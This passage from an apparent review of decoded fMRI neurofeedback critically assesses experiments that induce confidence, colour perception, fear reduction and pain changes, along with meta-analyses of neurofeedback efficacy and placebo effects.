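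The accuracy results make the experiment valuable. People are usually more confident when they see something more clearly, so a "confidence" decoder might really be detecting how clearly the viewer sees the dots. If so, inducing its target pattern should improve accuracy too. General alertness would also be expected to improve accuracy. Accuracy did not change, and upward and downward training had nearly identical effects on it (p = 0.867). With ten people, however, the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

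After upward training, people became significantly more confident about their wrong answers but not about their right ones, which the target pattern did not predict. Their ratings therefore became a poorer guide to whether they were correct. This makes it less likely that they had merely started using higher numbers on the scale, because that would have raised ratings for right and wrong answers alike. The researchers suggest that confidence in a wrong answer is easier to shift because the visual signal behind it is weaker. The result is still odd, because they built the decoder using only correct trials.

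It is less clear whether people reliably produced the target patterns. Cortese and colleagues found that the average score for the four regions, which determined the disc's size, did not improve markedly during training. They point out that at least one region scored above 0.5 in nearly every trial. But if each region independently had a 50% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed in 94% of trials without any learning. The regions are not fully independent, so the chance rate would be lower, but success by this measure is still weak evidence of control.

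Differences between people provide better evidence. People with higher scores on the second day of upward training gained more confidence (r = 0.70). The correlation for downward training was close to zero (r = 0.08), as expected if that training had little effect.

Two other details affect how far to trust the results. First, the experimenter knew which direction each person was training in, although participants did not, and they took the tests on a computer outside the scanner. Second, only ten of the 17 people with usable scans went on to training. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional behavioral changes within single participants* (2016), describes these ten as the people with the most accurate decoders. The accuracies in the published version do not support this, since the three weakest decoders belonged to people who trained, and none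 of the seven who dropped out met the published criterion for a weak decoder. The result is therefore probably not due to selecting participants whose brain activity was unusually easy to decode.

### Order and carry-over

Because each person trained in both directions, Cortese and colleagues could examine whether one training affected the next. They described each person's confidence with four quantities:

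- Δ is the rise in confidence from upward training in the first week.
- ε is the effect of downward training as a fraction of Δ, with a minus sign for a fall.
- α is the share of the first week's change that remains a week later.
- γ is the strength of the second training relative to the first.

If B is a person's starting confidence, someone who trains upward first reaches B + Δ, which becomes B + αΔ a week later and B + αΔ + εγΔ after downward training. For someone who trains downward first, the corresponding values are B + εΔ, B + αεΔ and B + αεΔ + γΔ.

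The researchers estimated Δ at 0.37, ε at −0.36, α at 0.83 and γ at 0.19. Putting these into the formulas gives the following changes from the starting level, in points on the four-point scale:

| Order of training | After first training | One week later | After second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then down | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.28 |
| Down, then up | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The same two trainings therefore leave people at different levels depending on their order. Someone who trains upward first ends up well above the starting level, because the later downward training removes only about 0.03 points. Induction in the opposite direction did not undo the first training. That matters for any attempt to reverse an unwanted effect, and for medical trials that give each patient two treatments in turn, because the effect of the first would carry over into the results of the second.

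These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for α runs from 0.53 to 1.13, so people may have kept anything from half of the change to all of it. The interval for γ runs from −0.16 to 0.54 and includes zero, which would mean the second training had no effect. A version of the model with γ fixed at zero fitted the data as well as any other.

Cortese and colleagues attribute the weak effect in the second week to interference, in which earlier learning obstructs later learning, as when someone who has learned one movement struggles to learn a conflicting one. Interference is plausible, but no participant trained in the same direction twice. People might respond less to any second round of training, either because the task has lost its novelty or because the first round produces most of the possible change. A group that repeated the same direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

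### How the experiments compare

The experiments below all come from the same network of researchers. Values of d use the spread of individual changes.

| Experiment | Pattern induced and region | People trained and days | Control | Change in behaviour | What did not change | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines: Shibata and colleagues | One of three angles, V1 and V2 | 10 people, 5 or 10 days | 6 people, tests only | Better at the target angle, d ≈ 1.8 | The other two angles | A separate day after training |
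| Colour: Amano and colleagues | Red instead of green, V1 and V2 | 12 people, 3 days | 6 people, no training | Grey vertical stripes look red, d ≈ 1.1 | Oblique stripes, though horizontal ones shifted towards green | 3–5 months |
| Faces: Shibata and colleagues | More or less liking, cingulate cortex | 12 people in each direction, 3 days | Opposite training, plus 6 people without neurofeedback | Liking up, d ≈ 1.4, or down, d ≈ 1.0 | 15 other neutral faces | 20 minutes |
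| Confidence: Cortese and colleagues | High or low confidence, parietal and prefrontal cortex | 10 people, 2 days in each direction | Opposite training in the same people | Up 0.37 points or down about 0.13, on a 4-point scale | Accuracy | 1 week, for the first training only |
| Motion: Wang and colleagues | A range of directions, V1 and V2 | 8 people, 3 days | 8 people without neurofeedback | Better within the trained range, d ≈ 0.9 | The untrained range, but the difference was not significant | At least a day after training |

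The face experiment provides the best evidence for specificity because it has the clearest controls, but its only test came minutes after training. The best evidence for duration comes from the colour experiment, which has the longest follow-up. However, that experiment had no test before training, and it found an effect on horizontal stripes that nobody had predicted. An experiment that trained separate groups towards red and green, and tested both groups before training and months afterwards, would combine these strengths.

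None of these experiments looked for effects far from the original task. Wang and colleagues changed the type of moving dots, and the face experiment included faces outside the training set. Nobody checked whether people who had become more confident about moving dots were also more confident about a memory test or an argument with a friend. The experiments therefore provide evidence of learned changes in particular responses, some of which last, but almost no evidence about traits.

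### Independent evidence

Mitsuo Kawato, a neuroscientist at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Kyoto, co-authored every experiment in the table, and several of his co-authors worked on more than one. Wang and colleagues worked at Brown University in the United States, so their experiment shows that the method can be used at another site, but four of them also co-authored the 2011 experiment.

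This concentration arises because the experiments are technically demanding and, according to Cortese and colleagues, few groups have been able to run them. Cortese's team released the scans from the colour, face and confidence experiments, along with those from two studies of fear. Outsiders can use the scans to check the original analyses and try different ones, but not to test whether the effects would appear again in new people.

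The closest independent support comes from *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024), by Iordan, Ritvo and colleagues at Princeton and Yale. They worked out what brain activity should look like if a person had learned to divide a set of unfamiliar shapes into categories, rather than starting from a pattern that participants already produced, and gave feedback that rewarded activity of that kind. Participants did not know about the categories. Afterwards, their behaviour and brain activity were biased towards the categories they had trained on, but not towards control categories, as one would expect from the induced pattern. This suggests that the basic idea works outside the ATR network, but it does not show whether the effects on colour, liking or confidence would replicate.

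Results from outside the network are mixed. In *Real-time neurofeedback to alter interpretations of a naturalistic narrative*, another experiment with Princeton researchers, feedback did not, on average, change how people understood a story, although the weak decoder and short training make the experiment a poor test of the method.

Other groups have used related designs to answer different questions. *Inducing a mental context for associative memory formation with real-time fMRI neurofeedback* resembles the colour experiment in that it pairs pictures of objects with feedback based on brain activity for faces or houses, then tests whether people associate the objects with one or the other. *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback* uses three sessions of feedback to make the visual cortex represent two objects at once. Its main outcome is how similar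 the representations of the two objects become in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so it mainly tests whether one brain pattern changes another. *Trial-by-trial fMRI-neurofeedback dissociates fusiform and occipital contributions to face detection and recognition* (2026) compares the roles of two areas that process faces. None of the three repeats an experiment in the table with the same target and test.

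## Trials on fear, phobia and pain

In fear studies, researchers reward people for producing the brain pattern of something they fear, such as a spider. They expect this to reduce the fear, even though people who earned money for producing the pattern of tilted lines became better at seeing those lines. A fear of spiders is partly an expectation that something bad comes with them, and that expectation should weaken if money comes instead. The result therefore depends on what the pattern is paired with as well as on what it represents.

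Psychologists already use this principle with real objects. In extinction, a feared object appears repeatedly without anything bad happening, while in counter-conditioning something good happens each time it appears. Exposure therapy, one of the most effective treatments for phobias, makes patients face what they fear, and some drop out. *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2018) cites an average dropout rate of about 16% across anxiety and trauma disorders, and 70% in extreme cases. Decoded neurofeedback might spare patients the distress of exposure if inducing the brain activity pattern for a spider, without their noticing, can replace showing them one.

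### A fear created in the laboratory

Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, tested the idea on a fear they had created in the participants. They first scanned people looking at red and green vertical stripes, and used their V1 and V2 activity to build a decoder that distinguished the colours with 72% accuracy. On another day they showed the stripes again and gave an uncomfortable electric shock on five of the 13 showings of each colour. Of the 24 people who started, six had no measurable fear response and one was too anxious to finish, which left 17.

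These 17 people then had three days of neurofeedback while looking at grey stripes. The target was the pattern for one of the two colours. The average score was at chance on the first day (50%) and slightly above it on the second and third (59% and 57%). A day later, the researchers gave four unannounced shocks to revive the fear and showed the coloured stripes again. They measured fear by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and by activity in the amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats.

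On the first two showings of each colour, skin conductance rose less for the target colour than for the other (d ≈ 0.64, p = 0.018). The amygdala also responded less to the target colour (d ≈ 0.54, p = 0.042). Nobody had used a strategy related to colour. During training, skin conductance was lower than it had been for the coloured stripes after the shocks, and it did not vary with the decoder's score, so the induced pattern did not seem to frighten anyone.

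The training closely resembled the colour experiment by Amano and colleagues, after which grey vertical stripes looked reddish. Koizumi's participants may also have started to see grey stripes as tinted, but the training could affect their fear only because they had learned to associate the colours with shocks. Knowing what a decoder detects is therefore not enough to predict how inducing the pattern will change behaviour.

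The experiment has three weaknesses:

- The decoder only distinguished red from green, so a pattern that scored low for the target colour scored high for the other colour and earned little money. The gap between the colours could come partly from this poor reward for the comparison colour.
- The experimenter knew which colour was the target.
- The target pattern occurred many times without a shock, so ordinary extinction might have weakened the fear even if the money had no effect.

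Koizumi and colleagues argue that ordinary extinction does not explain the reduction in fear. Their evidence comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that usually responds more strongly to a threat people have learned is over. In their experiment, it responded less to the target colour than to the other colour. Fear also fell most in people whose activity in this region carried the least information about the induced pattern (ρ = −0.52, p = 0.034). This suggests that another mechanism was involved, but does not show that it was reward. They also cite an animal experiment in which researchers used light to reactivate the memory trace of a frightening place and paired it with reward, which reduced the animals' fear. That is more direct evidence that pairing a fear representation with reward can reduce fear, because the researchers controlled the neurons themselves.

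### Decoders built from other people's scans

Koizumi and colleagues could build their decoder before participants had a reason to fear the stripes. A patient with a spider phobia is already afraid, and building a decoder in the usual way would mean showing them many pictures of spiders. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes this as a fundamental problem for clinical use.

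Taschereau-Dumouchel's team got around this problem with hyperalignment, a method for translating one person's brain patterns into another's. A voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another, but when two people look at the same pictures, the relations among their patterns are similar. Researchers can therefore find a rotation, shift and rescaling that line up the two sets of patterns. This is like laying one map over another by matching the towns that appear on both, then using the first map to locate a town missing from the second.

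Thirty people looked at 3,600 pictures in about an hour, 90 for each of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object. The researchers used 1,000 voxels from each person's ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that distinguishes kinds of object. To build a snake decoder for one person, they set aside the snake pictures and used the other 39 categories to find a transformation T for each person, which carries that person's patterns into a shared space. They could then translate a snake pattern x from person 2 into an estimate x′ of the pattern a snake would evoke in person 1:

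x′ = T₁⁻¹(T₂(x))

The other 29 people supplied enough translated patterns to train a decoder. Decoders trained this way were right 82% of the time on average, compared with 72% for decoders trained on a person's own scans and 50% for guessing. Translation loses some information, but the decoders trained on other people's patterns had up to 29 times as much data.

Although the target patterns came mostly from people without phobias, they also worked about equally well on three people with diagnosed phobias. This is convenient, but it means that the patterns represent the animal rather than the fear of it.

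### The double-blind test

Seventeen of the 30 people reported high or very high fear of at least two animals, but no diagnosed phobia, and went on to five days of neurofeedback. For each person, a computer randomly picked one feared animal as the target and another as the control. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which, a precaution rarely possible in psychological treatment. When asked afterwards to choose between the two animals, 47% of participants picked the target.

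The amygdala's response to pictures of the target animal fell (d = 0.62, p = 0.028), while its response to the control animal barely changed (p = 0.69). The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.031). This design also removes a weakness of the earlier experiment. The decoder compared the target with many other categories, so a low score did not require producing the control animal's pattern.

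Skin conductance also fell for the target animal only. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues report the comparison between the animals as F(1,244) = 2.13, p = 0.033, but an F of 2.13 would give a p-value of about 0.15. The reported p-value fits if 2.13 is a t statistic, so this is probably a labelling error. The 244 degrees of freedom, from only 17 people, imply that the analysis used individual trials, so its result depends on how well it accounted for repeated measurements of the same person.

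The researchers compare their effect sizes with those of exposure therapy, for which they cite a d of 0.42 to 0.68. This comparison makes neurofeedback look better than it should, because a weaker bodily response to photographs is a much smaller achievement than enabling someone who fears spiders to approach one, which is the aim of exposure therapy.

### Connectivity after training

It is unclear how the training reduces the amygdala's response, because the induced pattern seems to barely involve the amygdala. When people looked at pictures of an animal, activity in the amygdala carried information about the decoder's score. During neurofeedback, that information was found mostly in the ventral temporal cortex, which would explain why nobody felt afraid during training.

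Taschereau-Dumouchel, Chiba and colleagues (2020), in *Multivoxel Neural Reinforcement Changes Resting-State Functional Connectivity Within the Threat Regulation Network*, looked for an answer in the same 17 people. Before and after training, they scanned each person at rest and measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together. They planned four comparisons, between two regions involved in the fear response and two prefrontal regions that may regulate it:

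| | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Increased, p = 0.024 | No clear change, p = 0.35 |
| Ventral temporal cortex | No clear change, p = 0.73 | Increased, p = 0.005 |

There is only weak evidence for the interpretation that training strengthened the prefrontal cortex's control over the fear response. Only the result for the ventral temporal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. There was no untrained group, so five days of lying in a scanner might have had the same effect. Connectivity also doesn't show which region influences the other. In Koizumi's experiment, less involvement of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during training went with a larger reduction in fear, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation.

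The same paper includes participants' own ratings of how afraid the pictures made them feel. These ratings did not change significantly for the target animal (d = 0.10, p = 0.66), and the target and control animals did not differ significantly (p = 0.77).

### The 2024 phobia trial

*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, by Cushing, Lau and colleagues, reports the first clinical trial of the method for phobia. Each participant had diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. The researchers built the decoders from scans of 22 healthy people and showed the patients happy human faces instead of the animals they feared. This was the first test of decoders on people who had never seen the target pictures in the scanner.

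The researchers planned for 30 participants, with ten each receiving one, three or five sessions, but the pandemic slowed recruitment and their funding ran out. They randomised 23 people. Two did not finish the training, one felt nauseous during the tasks, and two closed their eyes or turned away from the pictures. That left 18 for the main analysis, six per group, which was too few to compare the three doses. The two who avoided looking at the pictures may have been among the most frightened, so the results are weaker evidence about severe phobias.

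The researchers assigned the number of sessions at random but not the target animal, which was always the one with the most accurate decoder. They then chose the control at random from the person's other phobias. The target and control animals could therefore differ in ways other than treatment, and interviewers had rated the target phobias as somewhat milder. Participants knew that the procedure was meant to treat phobia but not which animal it targeted, and they could not guess the target afterwards.

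The table gives the averages before and after training. The amygdala figures are relative to the response to an animal the person did not fear.

| Measure | Target animal | Control animal | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala response | 0.50 → −0.10 | 0.31 → −0.13 | p = 0.033 |
| Reported fear | 3.63 → 3.87 | 4.20 → 4.28 | No significant change for either animal |
| Reaction time | 1.00 → 0.93 seconds | 1.01 → 0.96 seconds | p = 0.055 |

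The main result is the interaction between animal and time, meaning the extent to which the amygdala's response fell more for one animal than for the other. Cushing and colleagues report F(1,15) = 5.52, p = 0.033. The partial eta-squared follows from the F value and its two degrees of freedom:

partial η² = (5.52 × 1) / (5.52 × 1 + 15) = 5.52 / 20.52 = 0.269

By the usual conventions this is a large effect. But the response fell by 0.60 for the target animal and by 0.43 for the control animal, so the control showed about 70% of the improvement even though the neurofeedback did not target it. Only the fall for the target was significant (p = 0.046, versus p = 0.14 for the control), but the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. After training, the responses to the two animals were practically the same (p = 0.91). The larger fall for the target reflects its higher starting point,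 which could be due to chance (p = 0.41).

A difference of 0.17 between the falls also seems too small to be significant. An F of 5.52 corresponds to a t of 2.35, so the standard error of the difference would have to be about 0.07. Each fall has a standard error of 0.29, so the difference could be that precise only if people's falls for the two animals had a correlation of about 0.97. The degrees of freedom of the follow-up tests imply a correlation of at most about 0.4. With a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, and a difference of 0.17 could easily arise by chance.

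The likely cause is that the analysis adjusted for each person's number of sessions and phobias. Unless researchers first subtract the average from such variables, the analysis can test the interaction for an imaginary person with no sessions and no phobias. Only a reanalysis can settle this, and until then the trial is weak evidence that neurofeedback had any effect specific to the target animal.

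The evidence on attention is similar. Participants judged as fast as they could whether an animal would fit in their hand. Before training, they were 67 milliseconds slower for phobic animals than for neutral ones, which suggests that the phobic animals distracted them. After training, they were 76 milliseconds faster than before for the target animal and 43 milliseconds faster for the control, a borderline difference (F(1,14) = 4.37, p = 0.055). Practice could account for much of the improvement. The analysis made the same adjustments as the amygdala analysis.

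The researchers had also planned to test skin conductance. Only nine people had complete recordings, and these showed no clear response to the animals they feared even before training, so they could not show whether training reduced it. The researchers did not follow up with participants after the final scan.

The trial therefore suggests that researchers can give this training to people with phobias without apparent harm, and without showing them the feared animal while building the decoder or during training. The amygdala's response to feared animals was lower afterwards, but the trial cannot show that neurofeedback lowered it, because there was no untrained group and people may have got used to the pictures.

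An earlier study, *fMRI neurofeedback facilitates anxiety regulation in females with spider phobia*, used conventional neurofeedback, in which people learn to change the overall activity of a brain region rather than a pattern of activity. Straight after scanning, the neurofeedback group was less anxious than the control group, but the difference was not significant. Three months later it had disappeared, and fear of spiders had fallen substantially in both groups.

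### Pain

For pain, researchers have targeted a pattern that predicts how people feel, instead of one that represents an object. In *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback*, Berman, Cushing and colleagues used two existing decoders, which some of them had helped build from other people's scans. The neurologic pain signature (NPS) tracks pain caused by a stimulus such as heat. The stimulus intensity independent pain signature (SIIPS) predicts differences in pain ratings that neither stimulus strength nor the NPS explains, and probably captures psychological influences such as expectation.

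The researchers randomly assigned seven people to raise their SIIPS score and nine to lower it, over three days with 128 attempts a day. They scaled each score against the person's own scores at rest that day. In the upward group, a score at or below the 30th percentile produced no disc, and one at or above the 70th produced a full disc. The downward group had the reverse scale. Nobody knew which decoder determined the disc's size, and the NPS score did not affect the feedback.

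The downward group learned to reduce its SIIPS scores (p < 0.001), but the upward group did not reliably increase its own (p = 0.20). Training had no detectable effect on NPS scores, so people did not just suppress all pain-related activity. Before and after training, everyone rated painful heat on the forearm from 0 to 100. In the downward group, people with lower SIIPS scores gave lower pain ratings on the last day, after adjusting for their first-day ratings. The upward group showed no such relationship.

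This result links differences in success to differences in pain among nine people, which is weaker evidence than a lower average pain rating in the downward group would have been. Berman and colleagues report p = 0.001, but their t of 3.27 with 6 degrees of freedom corresponds to p of about 0.017. The lower figure probably comes from their bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They resampled individual trials, which overstates the evidence from many ratings by a few people.

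The test could also have hidden a real effect. On the first and last days, the researchers found the temperature that each person rated at 50 out of 100, then ran the pain test at a fixed temperature based on it. If training had made someone generally less sensitive to pain, the second calibration would have raised the temperature and cancelled out much of the change.

Expectation is another possible explanation. At the end, eight of the nine people in the downward group and six of the seven in the upward group said they thought they had been training to reduce pain-related activity. Berman and colleagues argue that expectation is unlikely to explain the results because the two groups shared it. That argument applies to differences between the groups, but the main finding concerns differences within the downward group. People in that group who did well saw larger discs, so they had more reason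 to believe they had reduced their pain. In the upward group, a large disc would have encouraged the same belief while the induced pattern would have tended to increase pain, which could explain why that group showed no relationship.

### Separate systems or a weak effect?

In both studies of people's fear of animals that recorded fear ratings, the amygdala's response fell but participants reported as much fear as before. This matters because patients want to feel less afraid.

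One reading is that bodily responses to threat and the feeling of fear come from partly separate systems, so training can change one without the other. The 2020 paper by Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues gives three kinds of evidence for this. People with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain can still feel fear in some conditions. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala produced an emotional reaction in only one of nine patients. The amygdala can also respond to threatening pictures that people do not consciously see. If this reading is right, more of the same training might reduce the bodily responses further without changing the feeling.

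The other interpretation is that the training has an effect, but one too weak to change the ratings. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues note that participants had relatively little training and that few researchers think feelings are wholly unrelated to bodily responses. They add that the benefit may take weeks to appear, or that people may need to encounter the animal several times and notice that their body reacts less. Cushing and colleagues suggest that photographs may not have been frightening enough to reveal a change.

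The phobia trial counts against one version of the weak-effect reading, in which fear ratings fell but the sample was too small to detect it. Ratings for the target animal rose slightly, and the published 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.13 points. Ratings could have fallen, since the average was not close to either end of the scale. Participants also knew they were being treated for phobia, so a wish to please the researchers should have lowered their ratings.

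But the case for separate systems requires a reliable bodily effect, and the evidence for that effect is weak. In the phobia trial, most of the fall in participants' amygdala response to the target animal also occurred for the control animal. The 2018 experiment is stronger, but with 17 people, its estimate for fear ratings (d = 0.10) could be off by about half a standard deviation in either direction. The true effect on ratings could therefore be nearly as large as the estimated effect on the amygdala.

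On present evidence, a small or uncertain effect on the body is the simpler explanation. The two systems may still be partly separate, as evidence from brain damage and stimulation suggests, but these neurofeedback studies add little support for this. In language models too, self-reports may not match behaviour.

The choice of target may also matter. The fear studies induced a pattern that represents an animal, while the pain study induced one built to predict feelings. Only the pain study found a link with what people reported. Researchers could test this directly by rewarding people with phobias for reducing a pattern that predicts their fear ratings, and comparing them with a group trained on the animal's pattern.

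### The larger trial

A larger trial of the animal-pattern method, UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* (NCT06420557), could settle some of these questions. The researchers plan to enrol 60 people with phobias of more than one animal and compare three amounts of training. They will measure fear ratings, attention, willingness to approach the animal and the amygdala's response, and will test people again after four weeks. They exclude anyone who can already touch the animal without much distress, so participants should start with avoidance that training could reduce.

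Every group receives some neurofeedback, so the trial still lacks an untrained group. But a larger benefit with more sessions would be useful evidence, particularly if it appeared for the target animal and not the control animal, because getting used to the test pictures would not explain it.

No results were available in August 2026. PlainTrial's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-Reinforcement*, a copy of the registry record from 8 August, lists the trial as still recruiting, with a start date of 9 September 2024 and an estimated completion date of 30 September 2026. That completion date looked optimistic, because anyone who joined late would still need a four-week follow-up.

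## What reviews of many neurofeedback studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average, which is useful when each study is as small as those on decoded neurofeedback. However, the main meta-analyses mostly cover other kinds of neurofeedback. One kind, conventional fMRI neurofeedback, targets the overall activity of a brain region, such as the amygdala, or the connectivity between regions. In another, EEG neurofeedback, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and people learn to strengthen or weaken a rhythm such as alpha waves, which repeat about ten times a second.

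People in these studies also tend to know what they are trying to do. For example, researchers might ask them to raise activity in the amygdala by recalling happy memories. The pooled results are therefore only indirect evidence about decoded neurofeedback. They indicate how often control over a brain signal comes with a change in behaviour, but the overall activity of a region is a much less specific target than the activity pattern for one angle or one animal.

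### Brain activity changes more than behaviour

*The efficacy of real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback for psychiatric illness* (Dudek and Dodell-Feder, 2021) combined 105 effect sizes from 17 controlled studies, about half of them on depression. Of the 410 participants, 234 received real feedback. Most of the rest received no feedback or sham feedback, taken from an unrelated brain signal or another person's brain. Training was short, averaging 24 minutes of practice in total.

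| Outcome | Studies | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Chance that a trained person does better than a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity during training | 11 | 0.59 (0.44 to 0.75) | 66% |
| Brain activity after training, without feedback | 8 | 0.84 (0.37 to 1.31) | 72% |
| Symptoms | 17 | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.58) | 60% |
| Cognition, such as attention and memory | 4 | 0.23 (−0.33 to 0.78) | 56% |

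The last column converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen trained person does better than a randomly chosen control, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the treatment had no effect, this chance would be 50%.

Each figure for brain activity leaves out one study in which the controls did better. Including these studies lowers the figures to 0.52 and 0.68. The figure for symptoms is probably also too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. A statistical correction for this reduced the symptom figure to 0.25. More training did not clearly help. The effect on symptoms was 0.50 in studies with one session and 0.27 in studies with several, although this difference could be due to chance.

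Chiasson, Boylan and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Neurofeedback training on performance in laboratory tasks*, reviewed 64 studies of healthy people. They conclude that only a minority of studies found meaningful effects on cognitive and emotional tasks. This conclusion fits the fMRI studies better than the EEG studies, since at least half of the behavioural tests were significant in 41% of the fMRI studies and 52% of the EEG studies. Across all the studies, 44% of the individual tests were significant.

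Effect sizes are more informative than counts of significant results, because small studies often miss real effects. A study with 15 people in each of two groups would detect a d of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. The median d was 0.54 for fMRI and 0.43 for EEG, but when Chiasson and colleagues gave larger studies more weight, the averages were 0.27 and 0.32. Even these are probably too high, because they leave out effects in the opposite direction, which the original papers tended to report without statistics. The review includes a few experiments with decoded neurofeedback, such as the one on confidence, but too few for a useful separate average.

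Healthy people's control over the brain signal also improves only modestly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (Galang, Velásquez and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 groups of healthy adults and found that the signal changed by 0.32 standard deviations between the first and last sessions (0.40 for EEG and 0.19 for fMRI). This is compatible with the figure of 0.59 for psychiatric patients, because that figure compares trained patients with controls at the end of training. Someone who follows a good strategy from the start can do better than a control without improving from one session to the next.

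In the same analysis, neither explicit instructions nor rewards such as money made a detectable difference to learning. So not giving participants a strategy in decoded neurofeedback may not hinder learning much, although these comparisons between studies could easily miss a moderate difference.

If control over the brain signal caused the benefits, people who learned more control should benefit more. *The Clinical Impact of Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback on Emotion Regulation* (Tschentscher, Tafelmaier and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies and found something closer to the opposite. Among healthy people, between 50% and 75% of the tests for learning over time were significant, but behaviour improved in at most a quarter of the samples. Among people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), at most a quarter of the tests on brain activity were significant, yet behaviour improved in nearly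 all the samples.

This contrast is partly due to how the reviewers defined success. They counted a study as a behavioural success if the trained group improved on at least one measure, even if the control group improved just as much. Patients often join a study when their symptoms are at their worst and would have improved anyway, while healthy people have few emotional problems to reduce. The high success rate among patients is therefore weak evidence that neurofeedback helped them.

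Controlled trials show this gap more clearly. Berman, Cowansage and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, describe a trial in which people with PTSD practised lowering activity in the amygdala while listening to an account of their own trauma. Thirty days after training, they could do this better than people who had received sham feedback. But their symptoms had improved no more than the sham group's by the end of treatment, and success at lowering the activity did not correlate with symptom change. *Amygdala neurofeedback as an adjunct to residential dialectical behavior therapy* (2026) reports a similar result in people with borderline personality disorder who were already receiving intensive psychotherapy. Neurofeedback engaged the amygdala but brought no consistent extra benefit.

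The gap may exist partly because the amygdala is a broad target. It becomes more active in many different states, so people can change its overall activity without changing the state that causes their symptoms. Decoded neurofeedback might do better because its target is more specific, but that does not guarantee a change in how people feel. The fear studies described earlier also found a change in the amygdala without a change in reported fear.

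### Sessions without feedback and later follow-ups

Many researchers end training with a transfer session, in which people try to control the same brain signal without feedback. Dudek and Dodell-Feder's figure for these sessions, 0.84, is higher than their figure for training. They suggest that people may benefit from their earlier practice or find the delayed feedback during training distracting. However, the two figures come from different sets of studies and their intervals overlap, so people may do equally well with and without feedback.

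*A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* (Tursic, Eck and colleagues, 2020) also found that control often carries over. Of the 62 patient studies in its table, 25 have a clear transfer result, and 20 of these count as successes. The standard was sometimes low, since one study counted as a success when only one of its three patients achieved transfer.

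This kind of transfer is much narrower than the kind a trait requires. People are still in the scanner and still trying to change their brain activity, so success means they have learned a skill they can use on request. A trait would have to affect their behaviour when nobody asked them to do anything.

There is little evidence on how long benefits last, because most researchers test people only right after training. Only ten of the 62 patient studies in Tursic and colleagues' table include a later follow-up. In seven of these, improvements in symptoms or behaviour had lasted, for periods from two weeks to more than five months. But one of the seven appears to be the spider phobia study described earlier. Fear also fell substantially in that study's control group, so lasting improvement is not always evidence that neurofeedback had a lasting effect.

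Tests right after training could also underestimate the benefits. Dudek and Dodell-Feder cite a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or Tourette syndrome whose symptoms kept improving for weeks after training. They also cite a meta-analysis of EEG neurofeedback for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in which improvements lasted at least six to twelve months. These results make longer follow-ups worthwhile, but researchers need to follow a sham group for just as long to separate a delayed benefit from ordinary recovery.

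### The case for placebo and breathing

Robert Thibault and Amir Raz, then at McGill University, argue that much of the benefit of neurofeedback has little to do with the trained brain signal. In *The Psychology of Neurofeedback* (2017), they write that few experiments test whether feedback from a specific signal is necessary, and that patients' motivation and expectations seem to drive their improvement. They mainly criticize EEG neurofeedback. According to McGill University's *Are EEG neurofeedback benefits due to placebo effects?* (2016), they found that sham feedback improved outcomes as much as real feedback.

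Thibault, MacPherson and colleagues (2017), in *Neurofeedback with fMRI*, reviewed 99 fMRI experiments. They accept that people can probably learn to control specific brain signals, but note that few researchers have replicated the accompanying changes in behaviour. Many experiments also had no way to detect placebo effects. Fede and colleagues (2020), in *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions*, counted 53 published fMRI studies without a proper control group.

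Berman, Cowansage and colleagues' analysis of neurofeedback for PTSD supports the placebo explanation. In the results below, a negative d means that symptoms fell more in the neurofeedback group than in the control group.

| Comparison | Trials | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EEG neurofeedback against a waiting list, usual care or no treatment | 5 | −1.32 (−1.99 to −0.66) |
| EEG neurofeedback against sham feedback | 1 | −0.43 (−1.09 to 0.23) |
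| fMRI neurofeedback against sham feedback | 2 | −0.05 (−0.63 to 0.54) |

EEG neurofeedback showed about a third as much benefit over sham feedback as over no feedback, as one would expect if patients improved mainly because they believed in the treatment. But only one trial compared EEG neurofeedback with sham feedback, and a total of 48 patients completed the two fMRI trials, whose results are compatible with a moderate benefit.

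The psychiatric meta-analysis, by contrast, makes it hard to attribute the whole benefit to placebo. The effect on symptoms was 0.37 in comparisons with sham feedback and 0.38 in comparisons with no feedback. If placebo effects explained most of the benefit, the advantage over sham feedback should have been much smaller than the advantage over no feedback. However, both estimates are imprecise, and sham feedback is a fair control only if patients cannot tell that it is fake.

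Feedback can also affect people by making them feel successful. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* (2026) reports that people's sense of success influenced their mood even though training did not change their brain activity. Good scores may therefore improve a person's mood regardless of what the scores measure.

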